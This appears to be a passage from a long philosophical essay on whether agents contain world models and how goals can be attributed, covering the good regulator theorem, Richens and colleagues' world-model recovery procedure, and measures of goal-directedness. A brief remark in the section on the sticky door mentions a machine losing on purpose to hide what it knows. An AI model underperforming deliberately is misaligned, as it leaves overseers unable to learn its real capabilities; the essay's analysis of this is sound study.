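The proof is by contradiction. If an optimal regulator sometimes took one action and sometimes another in the same state, with different outcomes, it could choose the action with the more common outcome more often. The outcomes would then be less evenly spread, so their entropy would be lower. But an optimal regulator can't be improved, so all the actions it takes in a given state must have the same outcome. It can therefore use just one of them without loss, which makes its action a function of the state.

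Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system, but this is a very weak sense of "model". John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that their proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a wire from an outdoor thermometer to the heater would satisfy the theorem without reconstructing anything. Richens, Abel and colleagues observe in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that the function from the system's state to the regulator's action can even be constant. A regulator that does the same thing in every state could therefore count as a model of any system.

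Low entropy is also a strange standard of success. A gardener who never waters the greenhouse gets a constant outcome, since the plants die in every kind of weather. One commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly objected that if a city's streets tend to fill with garbage, a regulator can guarantee a constant outcome by doing nothing. Another replied that "good" here only means good at keeping things regular. That is a fair reading of the paper, but it means the theorem does without a goal only by counting neglect as success in cases like these.

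Wentworth defends entropy by arguing that we can choose which variable to keep constant. For example, we could record coin tosses after each outcome, with more tosses for worse outcomes. Keeping the entropy of this record low then amounts to avoiding bad outcomes. He accepts that the original proof doesn't cover this construction. The choice of what to record also brings in a goal, since it depends on which outcomes we count as worse.

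### Remembering before the task arrives

Wentworth repairs the theorem in two steps. He first gives the regulator some data X instead of the state itself. The simplest best regulator then responds to the data only through P(S|X), the probabilities of the different states given the data. It behaves *as if* it had worked out these probabilities, but it needn't have done so. (*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends this result to outcomes that depend partly on chance.)

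Wentworth then delays the task to force the regulator to store something. The regulator receives X, keeps a memory M, and loses access to X before a further input specifies which task it faces. He assumes that the regulator performs optimally and that M holds no more information than this requires.

For example, a carter hears a morning forecast of a 10, 40 or 80 per cent chance of rain. At noon he learns whether he is to carry hay or books, and decides whether to spend £1 on covering the load. Rain would do £2 of damage to uncovered hay and £4 to uncovered books, and dry weather would do none. The table gives the average damage to an uncovered load and his best choice.

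| Chance of rain | Hay | Books |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | £0.20, leave uncovered | £0.40, leave uncovered |
| 40% | £0.80, leave uncovered | £1.60, cover |
| 80% | £1.60, cover | £3.20, cover |

If he only ever carried hay, he could forget whether the forecast was 10 or 40 per cent. Because he may have to carry books, each forecast requires a different pair of choices, and he has to remember which of the three it was.

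Wentworth calls a set of tasks sufficiently rich if, whenever two pieces of data give different probabilities for the system's state, the best choice differs in at least one task, so the memory must differ too. When two pieces of data give the same probabilities, the best choices are the same, so the smallest memory is the same for both. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with P(S|X), and in this sense it is a model of the system.

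The result depends on the range of tasks. If we add a forecast of 30 per cent, the carter should still cover books and leave hay uncovered, so he can treat 30 and 40 per cent as the same. He would have a reason to remember the difference only if he also carried a third kind of load, valuable enough to cover at 40 per cent but not at 30.

The goals don't have to be sensible, however. A saboteur who wanted to cost the carter's employer as much as possible would make the opposite choice in every cell of the table but would need exactly the same memory. This improves on the viability measure, where the result depended on what a person wanted.

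A more serious worry is that the carter could remember "cover books but not hay" instead of "40 per cent". Both memories contain the same amount of information and correspond one-to-one with the forecast, so the theorem can't distinguish a belief about the weather from a list of instructions about cargo.

### Beliefs that an observer can attribute

Control engineers have a related result called the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham published in 1976. For example, the goal of a car's cruise control is to hold the speed the driver has set. To hold exactly that speed up a long, steady hill, it has to keep the throttle further open than usual even after the error in speed has fallen to zero, so it needs a part whose output stays constant when there is no error. If the road rose and fell at a regular rate, it would need a part that oscillated at that rate. Roughly, a controller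 that removes the error completely, and continues to do so if the car's properties change slightly, must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that the internal model principle and the good regulator theorem define "internal model" so permissively that the term applies to systems that don't use one. Many simulated creatures also perform tasks with apparently no model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that covers these cases too, but they do so by changing what it means to have a model.

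They treat the agent and its environment as two deterministic machines that exchange actions and sensor readings in steps. An observer specifies what *should* happen by picking a "good set" of combined states. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains a non-empty subset that the pair never leaves once inside.

A simple thermostat turns a heater on when the room is at 19 degrees and off when it is at 21. Each minute the room warms by a degree if the heater is on and cools by a degree if it is off. The good set is every state in which the room is between 19 and 21 degrees. If the heater is on at 19 degrees, the thermostat and the room cycle through four combined states: on at 19, on at 20, off at 21, and off at 20.

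We can now interpret the thermostat as having beliefs. When the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20 degrees, because those are the temperatures at which the heater is on during the cycle. When the heater is off, it "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21. These beliefs change much as a person's would. Someone who knew that the room was at 19 or 20 with the heater on would expect it to be at 20 or 21 a minute later, and if the reading was then 21, they would know it was at 21. At that reading the thermostat switches off, so it "believes" that the room is at 20 or 21. This is correct but less precise than the person's belief, and Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget details in this way.

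Their theorem states that an agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and always imply that its goal is satisfied. The proof is short because both descriptions refer to the same set of combined states of the agent and its environment. If the agent and environment never leave this set, the beliefs we derive from it remain correct after every step, and the converse also holds.

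A model in this sense can be wrong. If someone opens a window and the room falls to 15 degrees, the heater is on and the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20. But an observer who was satisfied with any temperature above 10 could have chosen a larger set that included "on at 15", and the belief would then be true. Virgo and colleagues accept this, and say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent.

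They also accept that some models are trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so we must always attribute the same belief to it. A detective's beliefs change with each clue, and in that case they expect the interpretation to reflect real knowledge of the case. This distinction seems right, though they leave the question of how to measure it to future work. Their definitions also treat the agent and the environment almost alike, so we could just as well say that the room regulates the thermostat and has beliefs about the heater. The theorem therefore doesn't help explain why a chart is about the coast rather than the coast being about the chart.

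One could remove the observer, they suggest, by studying every possible boundary and goal, or by taking the good set to be the states in which the system still exists. That second option makes survival the standard again. (They also see some resemblance to the free energy principle, but don't know whether there is a precise connection.)

### Asking an agent about a door

Richens and colleagues define a world model more strictly, as a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, where the estimates must be close to the true probabilities. They argue that any agent capable of a wide enough range of tasks must have learned such a model.

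They assume that the world has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, that the transition probabilities never change, and that the agent sees the current state and always has at least two actions available. The agent's policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action. An object whose behaviour doesn't depend on the goal satisfies half of all predicates on average, by the earlier count, but this kind of agent can change its behaviour to suit the predicate.

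A goal can require something to happen now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can also form a sequence, such as "clean the kitchen, then return to the charger", and the number of steps in the sequence is its depth. A goal may offer alternatives as well, so that completing any one sequence is enough. The agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If p is the true probability that an action leads to a particular next state, its policy then determines an estimate p̂ such that

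|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

When p is a half and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent competent to depth 51 and about 0.05 for one competent to depth 201. An agent can still be ignorant of rare events, because a small absolute error may be large compared with a very small probability.

The proof gives a procedure for finding the estimate. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens 70 per cent of the time. We offer it two tasks, each involving ten pushes. If it turns left first, it succeeds when the door opens at most k times. If it turns right first, it succeeds when the door opens more than k times. A competent robot picks the task it is more likely to complete. When k is 6, the chance of at most six openings is about 35 per cent, so it turns right. When k is 7, the chance of at most seven is about 62 per cent, so it turns left. A perfect robot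 makes this switch at 7 only if the door's true chance of opening is between roughly 65 and 74 per cent. More pushes would narrow this range, while a robot that sometimes chose the slightly worse task would make it less precise.

In effect, the procedure makes the robot bet. Flint objected to watching the vacuum cleaner's bets because it might lose on purpose. The theorem assumes that the agent does well at the tasks it receives, which rules out losing on purpose, so the theorem can't be used to detect knowledge that a machine is hiding.

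The result doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. To have the best chance of opening a door in one try, an agent has to know which of two levers is more likely to work, but not whether their chances are 90 and 60 per cent or 20 and 10. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of even a perfect agent of this kind give no information about any particular probability. Whatever the agent does is consistent with a world where all actions have the same effects, since every choice there would be equally good, and the probabilities in such a world could be anything.

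They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world of 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The low errors are therefore a good sign that the procedure is robust.

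The experiment is weaker evidence that competent agents in general acquire models, because these agents were built to learn an explicit model and plan with it, even though the procedure used only their choices. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) is a better test of that claim. It extracts a model from agents trained without one, using their estimates of how much reward each action will bring. For a simulated robot arm, training on four target positions was enough to recover an accurate model, and agents that performed better tended to have better models.

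### Which goals, and how many

The recovery procedure works only if we know the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, while other methods derive a goal from a policy and a world model. Their procedure derives the world model from a policy and a goal. We knew how Ramsey's chicken behaved but not what its goal was, so we couldn't tell whether it was avoiding poison or nourishment.

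Suppose the machine in the shipping container takes our signal for "open" to mean "shut". Asked about the sticky door, it would switch at 3 instead of 7, and we would conclude that it expects the door to open three times in ten. We could discover the mistake by watching the door, because the machine would do badly at the goals we thought we had given it. An observer could therefore look for an interpretation of the signals under which the machine does well. This test would rule out a pebble, which most definitions of fit could not do. A pebble would fail under every interpretation because it behaves the same way whatever signal it receives, and no single course of action achieves two incompatible goals.

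But a radio-controlled car would pass if we could freely choose how to read its signals as goals. For each question about the door, we could pick whichever button made the car turn the right way and count that as the signal. Only someone who knew about the door could do this, so the knowledge would be in the reading, as it was when we decoded a gravel path into the coast of Norway. To rule this out, we need to limit how signals can stand for goals, but the theorem takes that relation as given.

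Work published in 2026 relaxes several of the other assumptions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that see only part of their world and to agents that choose partly at random. Partly random choices still reveal what an agent has learned, because a competent enough agent must choose the clearly better task more than half the time. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) assumes good performance only on average over a set of goals, which fits the agents in the experiment better than a guarantee for every goal.

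Other results suggest that the original assumption is too strong. Richens and colleagues pointed out that even an agent with a high failure rate must have a very accurate model if it keeps to that rate over long enough sequences. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents whose actions are determined by the goal and the present state alone. They prove that unless such an agent is perfect, it will exceed any fixed failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal.

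Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible chance of success depends on that transition alone. An agent ordering something on a website may need to know exactly how the log-in page works but can be quite wrong about pages it never visits. If it does well on the goals that isolate the log-in step, its choices give an accurate estimate for that step. They also prove that, outside the goals on which an agent does well, any model consistent with its behaviour must differ from the real world to some extent.

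An agent with a single goal, like the carter who carried only hay, is at the other extreme. According to *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026), a policy that is optimal for one reward contains only part of the information about its environment.

The range of situations matters as well as the range of goals. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt, summarised in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), shows that an agent that does well under a wide enough range of interventions must have learned an approximate *causal* model. For example, in a room where a switch and a lamp always change together, an agent need only know that they do so to achieve any goal, but it must also know which one controls the other to cope after someone cuts the wire.

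### A book of answers

Someone could work out the best action for every goal and every history up to a certain depth, and print the answers in an enormous book. A clerk who looked up each action would be perfectly competent at those goals. Richens and colleagues' procedure would recover the probability that the door opens from the clerk's choices, although the clerk never estimates it and the book lists only actions. The book's author may have estimated it, but the theorem would apply equally if the book had been produced by chance.

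Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan, and that it doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" has become ambiguous, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. In that sense, the clerk's book contains a world model. But if knowing about the door means being able to apply the same estimate to a new kind of task, the book lacks that knowledge, because it contains nothing for a goal that its author left out.

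There is a practical reason to think real agents aren't like the book. The number of possible goals and histories grows so quickly with depth that no brain or computer could store a separate answer for each, while a set of probabilities for calculating the answers would take far less space. But this argument relies on limited memory, which isn't a condition of the theorem, and it suggests only that a competent agent must use some compact method. To find out which one, an observer would have to look inside the agent and interfere with its parts, as with the rat's place cells.

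An agent may also know more than its choices reveal. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a good model may plan badly, and their procedure could then miss what it has learned. The robot vacuum cleaner might also have an excellent model of human psychology but accept only instructions about floors. Its owner could work out how likely it is to get stuck under the sofa, but she couldn't test what it knows about people.

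## What a theory of goals has to supply

The procedure for finding out what an agent expects of a sticky door works only if we already know the agent's goals. Most other accounts of fit also needed a goal, under the name of success, function, viability or significance. With a good theory of goals, we could perhaps complete one of these accounts and define knowledge. The theory would have to meet four conditions.

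1. It should be physically specifiable, so that someone looking into the shipping container could find the goals without asking a designer.
2. It should allow failure. An archer who misses was still aiming at the target.
3. It should exclude a ball rolling into a bowl. If reliably reaching the bottom is enough for a goal, nearly everything that settles down has one.
4. It should not presuppose knowledge. If we must know what a system believes before we can say what its goal is, we can't use the goal to define knowledge.

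In *Teleology*, Tugby thinks that even thermostats and house plants arguably have goals. But a theory that also attributes a goal to the ball can't explain how Flint's builders differ from the ball.

### Feedback and fields

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed that goal-seeking is behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A homing torpedo detects the sound of a ship, measures how far off course it is, and turns to reduce the error. This description is physical, and it allows for failure because the ship may escape.

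It doesn't clearly exclude the ball. Near the bottom of a bowl, gravity pushes a ball back with a force of roughly

F = −kx

where x is the ball's distance from the lowest point and k is a constant. An autopilot that steers a boat back in proportion to its error obeys an equation of the same form. The philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a different difficulty. A cat may wait for hours beside a hole where no mouse lives. It gets no feedback from a mouse, because there isn't one, yet catching a mouse is plainly its goal.

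Ernest Nagel identified two marks of goal-directedness. A process is plastic if it can reach the same end from many starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it still gets there after disturbances. A ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl has both, so to exclude it Nagel added that the quantities involved must be able to vary independently. In a house with a thermostat, the heater could be on or off when the room is at 19 degrees, and the temperature determines which only because a switch connects them. The ball's position determines the force on it directly, without a connection that could be removed.

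This is a good way to exclude the ball, but it seems to count some of the Earth's chemistry as goal-directed. When the planet warms, rain wears away rock faster, which very slowly removes carbon dioxide from the air and cools the planet again. Temperature and carbon dioxide can vary independently, because a brightening sun can also warm the planet, so by Nagel's test the Earth may have a moderate temperature as its goal. Nagel might have accepted this, since, as Tugby explains, he thought that scientists could in principle replace all talk of goals with mechanistic descriptions. Tugby suggests that the water and rock cycles might well be goal-directed.

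The biologist Daniel McShea looks for the source of persistence and plasticity outside the thing that moves. A bacterium swimming towards sugar is inside a field, in which the sugar gets more concentrated towards its source. Wherever the bacterium strays within this field, the field can direct it back. The sound around a ship does the same for a torpedo. This explains how simple things can behave so reliably, but a ball in a bowl is also inside a field, that of gravity. The theory is harder to apply to someone trying to prove a theorem, who isn't moving through a field of this kind. McShea suggests that human wants act as a field inside the person, but then an observer has to recognise a want before she can find the field.

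### Targets, basins and bottle caps

In 2020, the year before he wrote about knowledge, Flint gave a more precise account of convergence. He defines an optimising system by a set of target configurations, a larger set of starting configurations called the basin of attraction, and a tendency to move from anywhere in the basin to the target despite disturbances. He considers the whole of a closed system at once, so nobody has to say which part is the agent. The builders and their building site form an optimising system. Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't, because moving one changes where they all stop. A satellite isn't one either, because after a push it stays in its new orbit.

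Flint's definition deals with a puzzle about bottle caps. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* criticises the idea that a thing optimises a quantity if it is much higher than it would be without that thing. By this standard, a bottle cap optimises the amount of water in the bottle, and Filan's liver optimises his bank balance, because without it he wouldn't be alive to earn anything. His later post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, argues that the same standard leaves out some real optimisers. For example, a woman might water her tomatoes every evening while a neighbour watches, ready to do it equally well if she forgets. The tomatoes would be no worse off without her, but she is still trying to keep them alive.

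For Flint, the capped bottle isn't an optimising system. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target is no smaller than the basin. A drop removed from the bottle also doesn't go back in. The liver is one part of an optimising system that also includes its owner and the economy. Flint accepts that a ball in a valley does qualify. He was defining optimisation, and he regarded goal-directed agents as a smaller class.

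*Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring optimization", since people usually care about optimisation because it is unusual, surprising or impressive. That may be true, but what surprises people depends on what they already know. We could instead ask how many kinds of disturbance a system can overcome. If someone puts a barrier in the valley, the ball stops, but a robot trying to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. One of Filan's commenters imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing equipment, which would stay on the bottle in far more situations than an ordinary cap. Counting disturbances gives a scale, with the ball near the lower end, but it doesn't tell us where goals begin. It also ranks a tree, which can grow back from a stump, above most robots.

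Flint mentions another property that seems more promising. A tiny change to a robot's memory can usually make it move a vase to a different place, while no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different place. We might therefore say that a system has a goal if some small part of it determines where it ends up, and that part can be changed without making the system less reliable. An observer could test this by experiment, without knowing what the system believes.

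But a marble run can pass this test without seeming to want anything. Suppose it has a lever that sends every marble into either the left bucket or the right one. Marbles dropped anywhere in the funnel reach the chosen bucket, and a touch on the lever changes which one that is. The test also doesn't distinguish goals from beliefs. Suppose a robot has orders to take a vase to the kitchen, and a map that shows the kitchen on the left and the hall on the right. Changing "kitchen" to "hall" in its orders sends the vase to the room on the right, and so does swapping the two labels on the map.

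Convergence theories have most trouble with mistakes that happen every time. A garden lamp probably disrupts a way of steering that worked well for moths before there were lamps. But if the garden has only one lamp, a moth will often end up there even after someone shoos it away, so the lamp looks like its target. Similarly, a thirsty man who walks towards a mirage will end up on dry sand from many starting points. We say he has failed because he wanted water and believed it was there. This kind of failure is hard to describe without mentioning what he believed.

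### Agents and devices

In Dennett's intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to a system together. We assume that the system is rational, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predict that it will do whatever would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. This is how someone could predict the chess-playing pattern in the Game of Life without following every cell. We could instead predict from the laws of physics, which Dennett calls the physical stance, or from what a thing was designed to do, which he calls the design stance. For Dennett, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable from the intentional stance.

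Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison between stances into a calculation. A "device" description says directly which output follows each input. An "agent" description gives a goal and derives the outputs by working out how to achieve it. The observer considers many descriptions of each type and averages the probabilities they give to the observed behaviour. If M_A is the average for agents and M_D the average for devices, and the observer starts with no preference between the two types, then

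P(agent | behaviour) = M_A / (M_A + M_D)

If the agent descriptions give a certain path a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the device descriptions give it 1 in 9,000, the chance that the system is an agent is 90 per cent.

This seems to exclude the ball. Orseau and colleagues consider a falling stone. Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola, but "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. Describing the network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo as a device would take a huge list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short.

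They tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing four coloured balloons. Described as an agent, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, and specifying which one takes 2 bits. Described as a device, it responds to its last move and the type of square in front of it. These have 24 combinations, each with four possible responses, so a complete table takes 48 bits. (A short path uses only part of the table, so the real difference is smaller.) Such a table easily describes a triangle that follows the walls, which none of the four goals would explain well.

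The answer depends on the observer's assumptions, as the paper's subtitle, "A Relative Definition of Agency", indicates. If we weight descriptions by length alone, a device description can include a planning program followed by the agent's goal, so calling something an agent can never shorten its description by more than the length of that program. If we also penalise descriptions that take a long time to compute, but don't count the time agents spend planning, almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest correcting this by doubling the penalty on the length of the goal. That adjustment is reasonable, but it doesn't follow from any fact about the triangle.

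### Measuring a mouse

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better we can predict behaviour by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

1. Choose a decision and a possible goal. Here the decision is which way to go, and the goal is worth +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't.
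2. Describe how a mouse with this goal would behave at each level of competence, assuming as little else as possible. This gives the formula P(towards) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β). When β is 0, the mouse chooses at random, and as β increases, it makes fewer mistakes.
3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. The formula gives 80 per cent when β is log 2, or about 0.69.
4. Compare this prediction with random guessing. The average logarithm of the probability that the prediction gives to the mouse's choice is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing it is log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness.

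A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always went left would score 0.

The measure gives sensible results in several cases. A system scores 0 for anything it can't affect. Doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. In a larger grid with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score fell as they made more of an agent's moves random. It also fell when they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, as it should, because doing well at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying.

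In the example with one mouse and one choice, the score of 0.19 nats (about 0.28 bits) is also the mutual information between the position of the cheese and the direction of the mouse. Like mutual information, the score doesn't distinguish seeking the cheese from avoiding it. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would score the full 0.69, even though we supposed its goal was to get the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues point this out, and note that one could give a negative score to anything that does worse than chance. But then the sign depends on which outcome we labelled +1.

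The measure also fails to exclude the ball if we count the ball's direction as a decision. Suppose someone releases a ball on the left or right side of a bowl, with equal probability. It always rolls towards the middle, so for the goal of reaching the bottom it scores 0.69, more than three times as much as the mouse. Orseau and colleagues could answer that physics predicts the ball's motion better than a goal does, but this measure only compares the goal's predictions with random guessing. The score also depends on the choice of target. Any system that always responds to a given situation in the same way gets the maximum score if the target is its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues advise against measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces.

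They also prove that if an agent affects a later outcome only through an earlier one, it is at least as goal-directed towards the earlier outcome as towards the later one. An agent with a goal for next week will therefore seem to have a goal for tomorrow. This makes goals easier to detect, but it means the score can't distinguish what an agent wants from what it needs to get there.

A successor from February 2026, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compares an agent's behaviour with the best possible behaviour, changes the environment, gives the agent tasks with several goals, and adds evidence from the agent's internal representations. Changing the environment should help because MacDermott and colleagues warn that a goal may predict behaviour well in familiar conditions only because it correlates with the real one. Examining representations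 should help to distinguish an agent that has lost track of its surroundings from one that has a different goal. But this requires us to decide what the representations are about, which is much of what we hoped a theory of goals would help us do.

### One behaviour, several minds

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that the difficulty isn't just a shortage of observations. They describe a mind as a reward R, which says how good each outcome is, and a planner p, which turns any reward into a way of behaving. If π is the system's behaviour in every possible situation, we are looking for a pair such that

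p(R) = π

Suppose a mouse always goes to the cheese. At least four pairs fit:

- The mouse likes cheese and chooses the best action.
- The mouse hates cheese and always chooses the worst action.
- The mouse cares about nothing, and its planner goes to the cheese whatever the reward is.
- The mouse chooses the best action, and its only reward is for doing exactly what it does.

All four predict the same behaviour everywhere, so watching the mouse for longer won't distinguish them.

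Armstrong and Mindermann prove that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the last three either, far-fetched as they seem. Suppose the shortest program that produces the behaviour π is L bits long. Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits also produces π, so the pair can't be much shorter than L. But a planner that ignores the reward and runs that shortest program, together with a reward of zero, is only slightly longer than L. This empty explanation is therefore always about as short as the shortest one. We can also turn the cheese lover into the cheese hater with two minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length.

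The true explanation may even be longer. Human planning has many particular biases, and separating someone's biases from their wishes takes information that we don't need in order to predict what they do. If a man orders a second dessert and regrets it, we can't tell from his behaviour alone whether the mistake was ordering it or regretting it.

This result leaves the planner open. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) instead requires the planner to be perfectly rational and leaves the beliefs open. It combines goal and belief in a "teleo-environment", which consists of the world the system supposedly thinks it is in and a signal for success. A rational system does whatever gives it the best chance of succeeding at least once.

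McGregor and colleagues prove that for any system whose behaviour doesn't involve chance, there is a teleo-environment in which that behaviour is the single best one. Being rational in this sense is therefore not limited to agents. We construct the teleo-environment by supposing that the system believes it will lose all hope of success if it ever does anything else. For example, a clock can be interpreted as ticking because it believes that one missed tick would ruin everything, and a pebble as keeping still because it believes the same about moving. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations aren't useful, but their theory doesn't yet include a way to rank better explanations above worse ones.

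### Choosing a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, conclude that we can't measure a system's agency except relative to a set of choices, which they call a reference frame. They start from a definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. In their view, each of these depends on a choice:

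- **Boundary:** When someone uses a stick to feel their way, we can count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- **Source of action:** A bird flaps its own wings, while a wrecking ball knocks over a wall. To state the difference exactly, we need a causal model, and whether we find an agent can depend on which variables the model includes.
- **Goal:** We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A reward of zero is consistent with any behaviour at all.
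- **Adaptation:** A rule that gives a different response to each input is adaptive if any change in output counts. If only a change in the rule counts, it isn't.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) similarly concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It also argues that looking for goals inside a system is problematic, because we need to say what would count as a goal.

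These arguments show that we have to make choices, but they give weaker support to Abel and colleagues' claim that the choices are arbitrary. The speed of a passenger walking along a train also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can still measure it because they know how to convert speeds between frames and agree about what stays the same in all of them. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames for later. Until someone provides the rules for converting between these frames, we can't tell whether agency is relative in the way speed is or only in the way beauty may be.

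### Ways to narrow the choice

Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that inferring goals requires assumptions we can't get from observation alone. We routinely make such assumptions about each other. If someone groans after losing at chess, we assume they wanted to win, because people usually groan at what they don't want. This works well with people, who have similar brains and can often confirm our guesses. It works less well with an unfamiliar machine in the shipping container, where the assumption that groans mean disappointment might be false.

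A different approach is to watch the system in more environments. If water is always at the left end of a maze, a rat that turns left may want water or may only have a habit of turning left. To help separate these explanations, experimenters can make the old location worthless, for instance by moving the water. If the rat stops going there after very little further training, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal (*The syntax and semantics of goals*, 2026).

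But it can't separate all of them. A perfectly perverse rat that hated water would also go wherever the water was, because in every environment the worst action for a water hater is the best one for a water lover. We can therefore use more environments to infer a rat's goal if we already assume that it is rational, but not to test that assumption.

Looking inside the system might do so. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's physical states change as the beliefs of a rational agent would, given a certain problem and goal. This is stricter than predicting behaviour, because the beliefs have to correspond to real internal states. Filan likewise wants a definition of an optimiser that refers to how the algorithm works, so that an engineer could find one in a program without running it. He says he knows of no such definition. A perverse planner might also be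 hard to recognise, because a machine that looks for the lowest score may differ from one that looks for the highest only in how we label the numbers.

One can also accept that goals are relative to an observer. McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that more than one attribution is permissible, because taking the intentional stance is a choice and there can be more than one way to do it. Chris Leong, commenting on Flint's work, similarly said that we can attribute knowledge only within an interpretative frame. He added that one could look for the simplest frame in which a system represents certain facts. That would rule out many elaborate decodings, but if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it won't find the system's goal.

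A relative answer might satisfy the owner of the robot vacuum cleaner if she could tell which frame best predicts what the robot will do. But two frames may both fit everything it has done so far and give different predictions about what it would do with more power. She can't tell which of them predicts better until the robot has that power.

### Which comes first

If we have to attribute goals and beliefs together, we can't first develop a theory of goals and then use it to supply what a theory of knowledge lacks. McGregor and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Hausman, start from the circle we met with Ramsey's chicken. They also show mathematically that goals can affect how beliefs seem to change.

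Imagine a stranded sailor who needs at least one message to reach the coastguard. Her first message gets through nine times out of ten. If it does, the coastguard switch to channel A, and if it doesn't, they stay on channel B. She can't tell which. She should send her second message on B, even though the coastguard are probably on A, because if they are on A they have already received her first message. Someone who saw only which channel she chose for the second message might conclude that she thought the coastguard were on B.

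In McGregor and colleagues' framework, we can always describe such an agent as updating its beliefs on the assumption that it hasn't yet succeeded, even though it has no evidence for this. They call this "value-laden filtering". They also show that under a different description, in which success can happen only once, the beliefs can change in the ordinary way. Both descriptions are permissible, so we can't tell from the agent's behaviour whether the goal has influenced its beliefs.

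Some theories do put goals first, but each has drawbacks. Convergence theories define a target without mentioning beliefs, but they have to count the ball, or something like it, as having a goal, and they can't account for the thirsty man's mistake. Theories of selected function handle mistakes better, because on these theories the moth's steering has failed to do what selection favoured it for. But they imply that a moth assembled by lightning has no goal, and they have to allow that a creature's own aims may differ from its functions.

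*A Matter of Time* (2026) looks for the most basic goal in an organism's need to stay viable. On this view, a living system generates its own goal by maintaining the organisation that keeps it going, whereas a machine gets its goal from a designer. The ball would then have no goal of its own, because rolling does nothing to maintain it. But the theory uses survival as its standard, which gave the wrong answer for the bird that risks her life for her chicks.

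A theory could also treat goals as representations inside the system. *The syntax and semantics of goals* argues that goals combine with one another and with new knowledge. Someone who wants to run the Boston marathon goes for practice runs, and if she also wants to avoid injury, she increases the distance gradually. This account attributes the right goal to the man in the desert, since a representation of water can guide him even where there is none. It also distinguishes the robot's orders from its map. But it first needs a theory of representation, and the most developed ones explain what a state represents by its function or its contribution to success.

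Tugby proposes that directedness may not need explaining in other terms. He thinks things have real powers directed towards outcomes that may never occur, as a knife can be for cutting even if nobody ever uses it. This account allows for failure and doesn't assume any knowledge. But if every power is directed towards an outcome, the ball's power to roll downhill is too, so we would still have to explain how goals differ from other powers.

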